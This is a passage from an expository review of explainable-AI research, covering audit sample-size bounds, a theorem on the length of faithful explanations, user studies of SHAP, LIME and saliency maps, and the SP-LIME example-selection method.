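Explanations of text repeat less often. In samples of 1,000 film reviews, about 44% of the anchors appeared only once. Exact SHAP values hardly ever repeat, so Dasgupta and colleagues also tried rounding them. Rounding raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95 on the census data but left it at zero on a chess dataset. They proved that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can show how consistent the explanations are, because those that are always right about similar cases can be indistinguishable from those that are right half the time.

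*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports hundreds or thousands of distinct explanations for the behaviours it analyses, which it describes as more than a human analyst can take in. A few of these explanations each apply to many images, while a long tail of others each apply to only a few. A reader could therefore learn fairly quickly what the model usually does, but would spend most of the reading on unusual cases.

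At 30 seconds each, 10,000 explanations take about 83 hours to read, or about two working weeks. The 1,024 rules of the 10-feature odd-number model take eight and a half hours, and the rules for 20 features take almost a year of reading day and night.

These figures don't include the work of connecting the explanations. A reader could find the interaction in the bank's first model only by comparing the two self-employed applicants, and 10,000 explanations can be paired in about 50 million ways. People can hold only a few explanations in mind at once, so by the second week the reader would be comparing new cases with ones they had already forgotten. Selecting a few examples saves most of this time but leaves most of the tail unread.

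### Checking explanations against the model

A computer can go through 10,000 explanations without getting tired. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many cases it would need to check that the explanations are true. They imagine a company that uses a model to screen job applications and has an interest in making the explanations look fair. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, sees a random sample of applications with the decision and explanation for each. The auditor can't look inside the model or submit made-up applications.

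In this set-up, an explanation of the decision on applicant x has two parts. One is a region Rₓ, which contains x and similar applicants. The other is a simple classifier gₓ, which is supposed to match the model f inside that region. For an anchor, the region is the set of people who meet the rule's conditions and gₓ gives them all the same output. For a gradient explanation, the region is a small ball around x and gₓ is linear. The explanation's error is

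share of applicants in Rₓ for whom gₓ and f disagree.

The auditor chooses the largest acceptable error, γ, and tries to estimate what share of explanations exceed it.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs to see other applicants from the region it covers. The difficulty therefore depends on *locality* (λ), the share of the population inside the smallest region that any explanation uses. If that region holds one applicant in a million, the auditor should expect to go through about a million applications to find one inside it.

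An auditor might hope to get round this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. For every auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the method gives an inaccurate answer at least a third of the time, if the sample is no larger than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two error tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, that the auditor allows, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The paper also describes a method that succeeds with a sample size of roughly 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²). When the tolerances are small, both formulas grow approximately in proportion to 1/λ.

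The lower bound is a worst case, and a particular company's model may be easier to audit. Because the bound's constants are mild, the proof rules out reliable auditing only up to about 73,000 applications, even if the smallest region holds one applicant in a billion and the tolerances are 0.01. The bound matters mainly because the requirement grows quickly as the regions shrink, and they can shrink very fast in models with many features.

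Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with data that lie on three nested spheres, with a third on each. The model outputs "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two, so one sentence again describes it completely. Suppose someone explains an output on the outer sphere with a ball-shaped region and a linear classifier. If the ball is large, a flat boundary can't follow the curve of the spheres, and the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the region. Otherwise, the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features.

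The outer sphere holds a third of the data, so covering it with explanations that do better than that takes at least 3^(d−2) of them.

| Features | Largest share of the data in one region | Fewest explanations that cover the outer sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 6,561 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 387 million |

Like the odd-number model, this example is artificial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect something similar with photographs, because an explanation that highlights the important pixels in one picture probably holds for almost no others. They infer this from how published examples look and don't measure it. They think anchors can be audited for tabular data with few features. Their results don't cover SHAP, which doesn't state a region where its numbers apply.

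The auditor's restricted access causes much of the problem. Someone who could run the model on invented applications could fill a small region with test cases instead of waiting for real applicants to appear there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access but don't specify what kind. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model near the cases they explain, and such explanations can still mislead.

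### How long a complete explanation has to be

A complex model can need many local explanations, and a complete explanation of even one output can be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. It also shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and remain accurate over a chosen range of inputs. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) relates the length of an explanation to the model's performance.

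They consider models that assign a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y for an input x, as language models do. Their standard for explanations is strict. A *completely faithful* explanation of the model's behaviour on x is a text from which a fixed computer program can calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Their theorem relates three quantities:

- The prediction loss, −log Q(y|x), is small when the model gives the correct output a high probability.
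- The length of the explanation is L·|eₓ|, where |eₓ| is the number of characters and L is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text).
- The complexity, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that produces the output y from the input x. Mathematicians call this conditional Kolmogorov complexity.

For every model, input and output,

−log Q(y|x) + L·|eₓ| + 2 log(L·|eₓ| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

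where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The proof turns the explanation into part of a program:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability of each possible output.
2. Build a code from these probabilities, giving likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y is at most −log Q(y|x) + 4 bits long.
3. Join the explanation, the codeword for y and a fixed decoder. Together they make a program that produces y from x. The term with the factor 2 pays for marking where the explanation ends.
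4. This program can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same job, which has length C(y|x).

Suppose the correct answer to a prompt is always the same list of 1,000 random digits. No program much shorter than the list can produce it, so the list's complexity is about 3,300 bits. A model that has memorised the list gives it with certainty and has zero loss, so a completely faithful explanation of the model must contain about 3,300 bits, which in practice means including the list. A model that has learned only the answer's length, and treats all digits as equally likely, can be explained in one line, but its loss is about 3,300 bits.

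Suzuki and Wang then average the inequality over all the inputs and outputs that a model meets. They conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a completely faithful explanation and an explanation that people can interpret. Their proof represents interpretability only by shortness, since no one can understand a text that is too long to read. They anticipate the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, like "01" written a million times. Such a text has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out.

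The random digits also show why they didn't measure complexity by how unpredictable the answer is. The list is fixed, so nothing about it is uncertain, and a bound based on uncertainty would allow an explanation of any length. Measuring the complexity of the environment's probabilities as a whole doesn't work either. Suzuki and Wang construct an environment whose exact probabilities take a very long description, although a model with a much shorter description predicts it almost perfectly.

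For a single output, the theorem can never require an explanation much longer than the output itself. A program can always print the output word for word, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than the output. For a loan decision with two possible outputs, the theorem requires practically nothing. For a 300-word reply from a language model, it can require at most about 300 words of explanation, which anyone can read. It can require a much longer explanation for an image with millions of pixels.

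Suzuki and Wang argue for human limits with a separate calculation about whole models. A language model's program and parameter file together explain its behaviour completely. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, takes up 28 billion bits at only 4 bits per parameter. An adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 billion bits in a year without sleep, so reading the file would take seven years. Memorising it would be even harder, since the file is about 120,000 times as long as the record for reciting pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

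This establishes that nobody can read the parameter file, but a shorter complete explanation might exist. The theorem can't give the minimum length of such an explanation, because no general method can compute C(y|x). Suzuki and Wang suspect that no small program can generate good text, because nobody managed to write one before large language models. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on past failures rather than a measurement.

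Their measure also leaves out the time needed to use an explanation, so a short explanation can meet the theorem's standard and still be useless to a person. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but no one can work out all those moves from the rules.

The theorem bounds the length of each local explanation, but not the number a reader needs. Suzuki and Wang point out that a complete global explanation must be at least about as long as the local ones, because it contains the information for every input. It may have to be far longer. Suppose a model has memorised a different list of random digits for each of a million prompts. Each local explanation is a page or less, but learning one list doesn't help a reader predict the others, and a complete global explanation can't be short because it has to contain them all. This problem differs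 from that of the odd-number model, which has a short global explanation that readers can't learn from local rules.

Both problems arise from requiring explanations to include every detail. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful ones to later work. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. For the model with a million lists, the sentence "It answers these prompts with digits it has memorised" omits almost all the information in the model, but it may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the model repeats its training data.

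## What people conclude from a series of local explanations

A loan officer may read only a few dozen local explanations and form an opinion of the whole model from them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested how accurate such opinions are and how confident people are in them.

### Sixteen loans at a time

Participants played private lenders on a fictional website where people apply for loans. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted how likely each applicant was to default. The forest had 100 trees but used only seven features, including credit history, self-employment and number of dependents. Five features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so the model could distinguish only 384 kinds of applicant.

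The explanations appeared in a table of 16 applicants. Cells were red where a feature raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. Larger SHAP values had stronger colours, and participants could hover over a cell to see the exact value. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points, starting from an average of 32%. Participants could sort the table, swap the 16 applicants for another 16, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

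The researchers recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and supervised them by video call. Another 107 took part without supervision through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The study had five stages:

1. The crowd workers spent about five minutes looking at 16 predictions without explanations. The supervised group skipped this stage.
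2. Everyone explored the table of explanations for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
4. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. They saw the right answers, with SHAP explanations.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features, a 4 meant they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the features interact.

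| Average rating after | Supervised group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel that they understood the model better, but both groups did poorly on the eight-question test. Six questions asked them to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got 2.85 questions right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

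Random guessing is easy to beat. Two of the six applicants had a predicted risk between 0 and 20%, so someone who chose that range every time and guessed on the other two questions would also average about 2.7. The participants did know more than such a person would, because their wrong answers tended to be close. They missed the right answer by an average of 1.07 steps in the supervised group and 1.22 among the crowd workers, while random guesses would have missed by 1.7.

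Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the scores can't show whether the explanations helped. Participants also saw the model's prediction for every applicant in the table and may have learned as much from the predictions as from the explanations.

By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The crowd workers' average fell below its level before they saw any explanations.

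### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In their experiments, as described by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, tried to explain them or answer questions about them, and then consistently lowered their ratings. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People usually notice when they don't know a country's capital, but it is much less obvious what a complete explanation of the tides would include.

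Rozenblit and Keil proposed four reasons for the illusion. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and they mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also have no clear idea what a full explanation would look like and little practice in giving one. Chromik and colleagues expected the first two to matter most with SHAP. A lender who has studied 16 applicants may form a rule of thumb from them and not notice that it doesn't fit other applicants until she has to use it. She may also feel that she understands the model because she can name its seven features and has seen each raise or lower the risk.

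The supervised group behaved much as this account predicts. Their ratings fell significantly when they tried to describe the model in writing, with 48% lowering their rating. The crowd workers' ratings barely changed until they saw the right answers, when 67% lowered them. They had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the supervised group. Chromik and colleagues think the crowd workers relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their understanding.

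The crowd workers' results are weaker evidence of the illusion, because anyone who has just learned that they got a third of a test right has good reason to rate their understanding lower, whatever caused the mistakes. The results do show that the crowd workers had been overconfident and that writing a description hadn't been enough to correct this.

Technical training may not prevent the problem. According to Chromik and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems with the data or the model. Chromik and colleagues also cite Collaris and colleagues (2018), who found that users of a fraud-detection system didn't question its local explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

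### Rules made from a few cases

Six people in the supervised group thought aloud while they explored the table. They began with the colours, looking for cells that didn't match the rest of their column. One went through the features one by one, looking for rules that always applied. Another sorted the table, swapped the applicants several times and soon decided that credit history affected the prediction in the same way whatever the other features were. After a few more swaps, he found an applicant who didn't fit this rule.

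Such outliers guided most participants. When they found one, they often entered the same applicant into the simulator and changed one feature at a time, or compared two similar applicants to see what differed. This is a sensible way to discover that features interact, and all six participants did so. However, they often overestimated or underestimated the strength of the interactions, and some said it was hard to tell when an outlier was part of a general pattern.

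When an effect clashed with their expectations, participants looked for a short anecdote to remember it by. One participant's anecdote was that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, which the participant thought made no sense. The anecdote left out gender, which also affected the result. Even among self-employed rural applicants, the other five features can take 64 combinations of values, so a few applicants can't show whether the anecdote holds for all 64.

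Some participants also assumed that effects always run in one direction, so if a second dependent raises the risk, a third should raise it further. When they saw otherwise in the table, they called the model's behaviour illogical. A random forest has no such constraint, because its trees can treat two dependents differently from both one and three.

The study included only six people, so it can't show how common these habits are. But the habits suggest how someone can read a series of correct explanations carefully and still misunderstand the model.

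### Four causes of failure

Someone who predicts a model's output wrongly after reading local explanations may have gone wrong for several reasons. In the bank's model described earlier, self-employment raises scores in the city and lowers them in the countryside. Suppose a reader wrongly expects a self-employed applicant in the countryside to get a high score. At least four things could have caused the mistake:

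- Forgetting: she read about such an applicant last week but no longer remembers the result.
- An unrepresentative sample: nobody she read about was both self-employed and from the countryside. If one applicant in five is self-employed, this group makes up a tenth of the total, and a random sample of 16 applicants will miss it 19% of the time.
- Unfaithful explanations: the explanation attributed the low score to something else, such as the applicant's age, which the model doesn't use.
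- Wrong inference: she read and remembers correct explanations of the city applicants' scores, but assumed that self-employment has the same effect everywhere.

The causes need different remedies. Notes help a reader who forgets, but if they cover only city applicants, she will still make the same mistake.

All four could have affected the participants in Chromik's study. Some of those who thought aloud relied on colours and anecdotes they remembered when they described the model in writing. The sample was also unusual. The researchers chose equal numbers of applicants from each combination of predicted and actual outcome, so half the predictions in the table were mistakes, although the model was wrong about only 17% of the applicants in its validation data. A typical sample of 16 would have contained about three mistakes. Chromik and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values can be unfaithful,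 and those who thought aloud made several wrong inferences in their comments.

The study doesn't show that limited memory caused the low scores, because every participant had access to the same kind of table and the researchers varied neither the number of explanations nor the load on memory. They could have tested the effect of memory by letting only half the participants consult the table during the test. Giving different groups 8, 16 or 32 explanations would have tested the effect of quantity.

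### Hidden and visible examples

Hase and Bansal come closer to a test of forgetting, because their two simulation tests placed different demands on memory. In the forward test, participants couldn't look back at the 16 examples while predicting, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, each explanation stayed beside the edited input it was meant to help with.

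Explanations seemed to help more when they stayed in view. Averaged over the five explanation methods, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points in the counterfactual test and hardly changed in the forward test. The difference was largest for the prototype method, which explains an output by comparing the input with a typical example. With this method, accuracy rose by 9.5 points (plus or minus 8.6) in the counterfactual test and fell by 2.6 points in the forward test, a drop well within the margin of error.

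Hase and Bansal suggest that the prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. But besides relying more on memory, the forward test requires a bigger inference, because its questions are about different inputs instead of edited copies of the explained ones. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the examples on screen throughout. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a neural network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. Above each photograph they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half the participants also saw a *saliency map* for each of those 12, which highlighted the pixels that contributed most to the network's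 output.

Participants with saliency maps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (wrongly in four of them). Participants had no way of knowing this, but the comparison shows how little they could predict even with the examples in front of them.

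Forgetting can't explain much of this failure. Participants' comments suggest that they learned something from the maps, but that it was of limited use for prediction. When the researchers asked which features the network responded to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were parts of the animal or things near it, such as legs, ears or a saddle. Among people without maps, the figure was 55%, and they mentioned the background and colours more often. Knowing that the network responds to a horse's legs doesn't tell someone whether it will still recognise the horse if grass hides them. To predict that, they would also need to know how much the legs matter and whether other features can make up for them.

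Like LIME's image patches, saliency maps can't show properties of the whole photograph, such as contrast and lighting. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, because there was hardly any evidence to display. Participants correctly predicted the network's result for 79% of the photographs in which it recognised the animal, but for fewer than half of those in which it made a mistake. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%.

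People may ignore some examples even when all of them stay visible. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants given too many examples tended to look at a random subset, so the researchers settled on 12 as a compromise between too many and too few. Participants also got confused when the questions kept switching between different kinds of object, so the final study used only cats and horses. Someone who reads explanations of many different outputs at work would face both problems.

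### Cases near a decision boundary

A model's *decision boundary* separates inputs that get one output from inputs that get another. Near this boundary, a small change to the input can change the output, so a rule of thumb based on typical cases is more likely to fail. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) examined how well LIME and SHAP prepare people for such cases. The 46 participants had experience in machine learning or data science, and each used only one method.

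The model sorted apartments into low, medium and high prices using five features. In a trial, participants interpreted the explanations according to their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main study.

Participants first studied explanations of three low-priced apartments, then answered questions about how the features affected two more, the first far from the boundary and the second close to it. With SHAP, average scores fell from 8.2 for the first apartment to 5.6 for the second. With LIME, they were about the same for both (5.4 and 6.0). Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so fatigue might account for some of the drop, though practice should have raised scores.

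The researchers asked 20 participants which of the two apartments they found harder, and 15 chose the first. Several said the charts made more sense by the time they reached the second. Yet none of these 15 got the questions about the second apartment right. Like the crowd workers in Chromik's study, they had become more comfortable with the explanations without understanding the model well enough to answer correctly.

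In the next task, participants saw one explained example from each price class and predicted the model's output for two apartments it had misclassified. They gave 20 correct answers out of 48 with LIME and 15 out of 44 with SHAP, while random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. Participants then saw more explanations of cases near the boundary, including some that the model had misclassified, and answered the same questions again. Correct answers rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP.

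This supports the idea that an unrepresentative sample had caused some of the errors. The first examples were all cases the model had got right with high confidence, and the questions were about its mistakes. But the participants were also answering the same questions about the same apartments a second time, and no group repeated them without the extra examples, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition.

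Participants' complaints point to a difficulty that arises only when people read several explanations. LIME gave different ranges for the same feature in different explanations. It might attribute one low price to F1 being below 0.26 and another to F1 being between 0.26 and 0.36. Participants saw this as a contradiction, although both statements can be true. SHAP scaled each apartment's chart separately, so a small contribution in one chart could have a longer bar than a large contribution in another. Each chart was accurate on its own, but people who compared bars across charts drew the wrong conclusion.

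About three-quarters of the participants said the explanations in the second task didn't give them enough information to deal with a new case. They said this after trying to answer questions about new cases, which most of Chromik's participants had not yet done after exploring the table.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, designed a study in which wrong inference is the most likely cause of failure. The explanation stayed on screen while participants answered questions about it, so they didn't have to remember it. The questions were about that one explanation, so the choice of examples couldn't mislead anyone. The researchers also used a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability) and a decision tree, which are simple enough to guarantee that the explanations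 were faithful.

The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw predictions of whether someone had a high or low risk of disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall;
- a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two of their features changed and the rest stayed the same;
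- a counterfactual, such as a statement that the person would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30;
- the model itself, as a set of equations or a tree diagram.

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation could confirm or refute only one of them. For example, the chart of two features, glucose and BMI, can show whether raising a person's glucose level to 135 would make them high-risk. But because the chart doesn't vary the other features, it can't show whether glucose and BMI influence the prediction more than any other feature.

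Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 85% of the time with the two-feature chart, 68% with the chart of overall importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation left open. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% correctly answered that the statement was impossible to infer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. People also over-interpreted the explanations they understood best more often than most others.

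People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Participants who correctly judged more statements about what an explanation contained were no better at judging statements that went beyond it.

Some of these errors may come from the format of the test. People may avoid answering "impossible to infer" because it feels like admitting they haven't understood, and a loan officer who isn't taking a test may draw no conclusion at all. The study also used only one explanation per model, so it can't show whether seeing more explanations corrects a wrong inference or reinforces it. It does show that people can misread a model even when the explanation is faithful and they have forgotten nothing.

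It can be hard to tell whether a person misread an explanation or the explanation misrepresented the model, as a film review from Hase and Bansal's experiment shows. The model rated the review positive, but the rating turned negative after the researchers changed three words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor for the original review had one condition, that the review contained "bittersweet". This rule doesn't apply to a review without that word, so a participant who used it to predict the new rating was reading too much into it. LIME, however, had given the changed words such small weights that even a careful reader would have expected the rating to stay the same. After seeing the explanations, participants got 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on their earlier answers.

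### What each experiment can isolate

The table shows which of the four causes could have contributed to people's mistakes in each experiment.

| Experiment | Forgetting | Unrepresentative sample | Unfaithful explanations | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and colleagues | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hase and Bansal, forward test | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
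| Same study, counterfactual test | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Jalali and colleagues | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Xuan and colleagues | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Isolated |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of forgetting. The best evidence that forgetting matters is what Hase and Bansal's participants said about their own difficulties. People also did poorly when the examples stayed visible, so they must fail for other reasons too. An experiment on forgetting would need to give everyone the same examples and faithful explanations, and vary only whether people can look back at them.

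Replacing human participants with language models can't fill this gap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful explanations are to people by training a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, using the explanations. The second model has the same architecture as the first and receives the explanations again with every new input, so it never has to remember them. This may be a reasonable way to measure how much information the explanations contain, but a method could score well on this test and still overwhelm a person who has to remember 16 examples.

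### From single cases to the whole model

Someone can understand every case they have seen and still misunderstand the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of why. It distinguishes three things a person might want to know: the true answer for each input, the model's output, and whether the model is wrong. A person's idea of each depends partly on their *intuitions*, meaning what they already know or believe about the task.

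Let g be the model and gᴴ the person's idea of it. The person understands the model locally at an input x if

gᴴ(x) = g(x)

and understands it globally if this holds for every input. As soon as someone sees the output for x, they know g(x), so their local understanding of the output is perfect. No explanation can improve it. What they will predict for the next input is a separate matter.

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about local understanding. An explanation derived from the model can help a person work out the model's output if that output is hidden. If the output is visible, such an explanation can't help them judge the true answer or spot a mistake unless they also have relevant intuitions. They illustrate this with an imagined alien who can't read any human language and sees that a model has labelled an article "sports" because of the word "basketball". The alien can learn that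 the model connects this string of symbols with that label, but can't tell whether the connection makes sense.

Neither theorem covers global understanding, though Chen and colleagues note that this is often the actual goal. In an appendix, they extend their account to a series of cases, where each output and explanation can change the person's intuitions. Those intuitions then shape the person's idea of the whole model and how they interpret the next case. Global understanding therefore depends on how people revise their beliefs between cases, and the paper leaves open how they do this.

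The explanation of a self-employed city applicant's score in the bank's model is equally consistent with the bank favouring the self-employed everywhere or only in the city. A loan officer who wrongly concluded that it favours them everywhere would grow more confident after seeing a hundred more explanations of city applicants' scores, but a single countryside applicant could reveal the mistake.

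People's conclusions depend partly on what they already believed. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented predictions of whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, based on education and age. Some participants saw the names of the two features, and others saw only "Feature A" and "Feature B". Participants who didn't see the names couldn't use their intuitions, and they agreed with the predictions more often. Those who saw the names were more likely to agree if the explanation fitted their intuitions.

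The experiment measured agreement with single predictions, so it doesn't show how people develop a general picture of the model. But its results are consistent with those think-aloud participants in Chromik's study who treated unexpected effects as illogical. A reader who accepts the explanations that fit her expectations and dismisses the others as oddities can read a balanced set of cases and still form a one-sided idea of the model.

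Feedback may help people correct their ideas. In Chromik's study, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said he would understand the model much better if he could repeat the whole cycle. No participant repeated it, so the study can't show whether he was right.

A loan officer gets many such chances, but over months and with other work in between. The supervised participants in Chromik's study took 38 minutes on average, those in Xuan's about 13, and those in Jalali's about an hour. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies lasting days or weeks, in which people can explore many more cases. Participants would then have more time to discover their mistakes, but also to forget what they had read.

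## Choosing which examples to show

Most people will see only a handful of explanations of a model, so what they learn depends on which ones they see. A random handful tends to be repetitive because most inputs are ordinary. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick"), a method for choosing a more varied set.

### How SP-LIME picks

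SP-LIME starts from a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. It runs LIME on every input in a dataset and arranges the results in a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of input i, ignoring its sign. For text, the importance of feature j is

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

so a word that matters in many explanations counts for more than a word that matters in few. The score of a set V of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it:

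c(V) = sum of Iⱼ over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one i in V

SP-LIME aims to find the highest-scoring set of at most B explanations. Checking every possible set takes too long with a large dataset, so it builds the set greedily. It starts with the explanation that has the highest score, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the set's score most, until it has B explanations.

The table shows invented explanations of four loan decisions, with a budget of two.

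| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Years in job | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Importance | √16 = 4 | √9 = 3 | √4 = 2 | √4 = 2 | √1 = 1 |

A and B have the largest weights, but both are about income and debt, so someone who picked these two would see only those features, for a score of 7. SP-LIME also starts with A, which ties with B at 7. B would then add nothing, D would add 1 for place, and C would add 4 for late payments and years in the job. SP-LIME therefore picks C and reaches 11 out of a possible 12, leaving out only place.

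In this example no other pair scores higher. In general, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%. This is because an explanation never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set, a property called submodularity. If the greedy set scores below the best set, adding all B members of the best set would close the gap. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap on its own, and the greedy method picks an explanation at least as good. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best score, which is a quarter for a budget of two and approaches 1/e as the budget grows.

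The computer does this work before anyone reads an explanation. With 2016 software on a laptop, LIME took less than 3 seconds to explain one output from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one from an image classifier. At 10 minutes each, explaining the outputs for 10,000 photographs one after another would take about 69 days.

### What the score leaves out

The guarantee applies to the score, which measures how many important features a person has seen. A feature counts as shown after it appears once, regardless of its sign or size in that example or its effect in others.

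In the bank's model from earlier, self-employment raises scores in the city and lowers them in the countryside. Suppose every explanation gives a nonzero weight to both employment status and place, as the SHAP explanations did. Once SP-LIME has picked a self-employed applicant from the city, it counts both features as shown. Adding a self-employed applicant from the countryside would then not increase SP-LIME's coverage score, even though the reader most needs that explanation. Counting a feature's positive and negative weights separately would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't help if self-employment added 20 points in the city and 2 in the countryside.

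The score also favours common features by design. The square root reduces their advantage, but a feature with a given weight in all 10,000 explanations still scores 100 times as high as one with that weight in a single explanation. A small budget therefore goes to the features that affect most people.

### Tests with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the picked examples on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting". They trained a second version on data with many such words removed. The original scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup messages and the cleaned version 88.6%, so anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the original. But on a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

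People recruited on Mechanical Turk saw explanations of two classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each person saw six documents, with six words in each explanation, and each version of the test had 100 participants. They were good at identifying the better classifier even with random documents, and considerably better at it with picked ones.

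The good results with random documents make sense because the fault was common. "Posting" alone appeared in 22% of the training messages, and a word that common will appear in at least one of six random messages 77% of the time. The participants also had only two options and knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" was a bad clue. They could choose correctly without predicting either classifier's output for a new message, so this wasn't a simulation test.

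In a second experiment, people with no training in machine learning tried to repair the original classifier. Ten participants each saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words they would delete. The researchers retrained the classifier on each person's choices, showed each of the ten results to five new people, and repeated the process, producing 250 classifiers after three rounds. The repairs improved accuracy on the web pages, especially when SP-LIME had picked the examples. Each sequence of three people deleted an average of 200 words with picked examples and 157 with random ones. A sequence could have seen at most 300 different words, so those with picked examples deleted at least two-thirds of what they saw, on average. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. Because the explanations changed after each repair, a small number of examples helped more than it would have with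 a fixed set.

In the paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The 27 participants, who worked or studied in machine learning and related fields, first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, one was a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, and one was a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Then they saw the explanations, which highlighted the patches of the image that mattered to the prediction.

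| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

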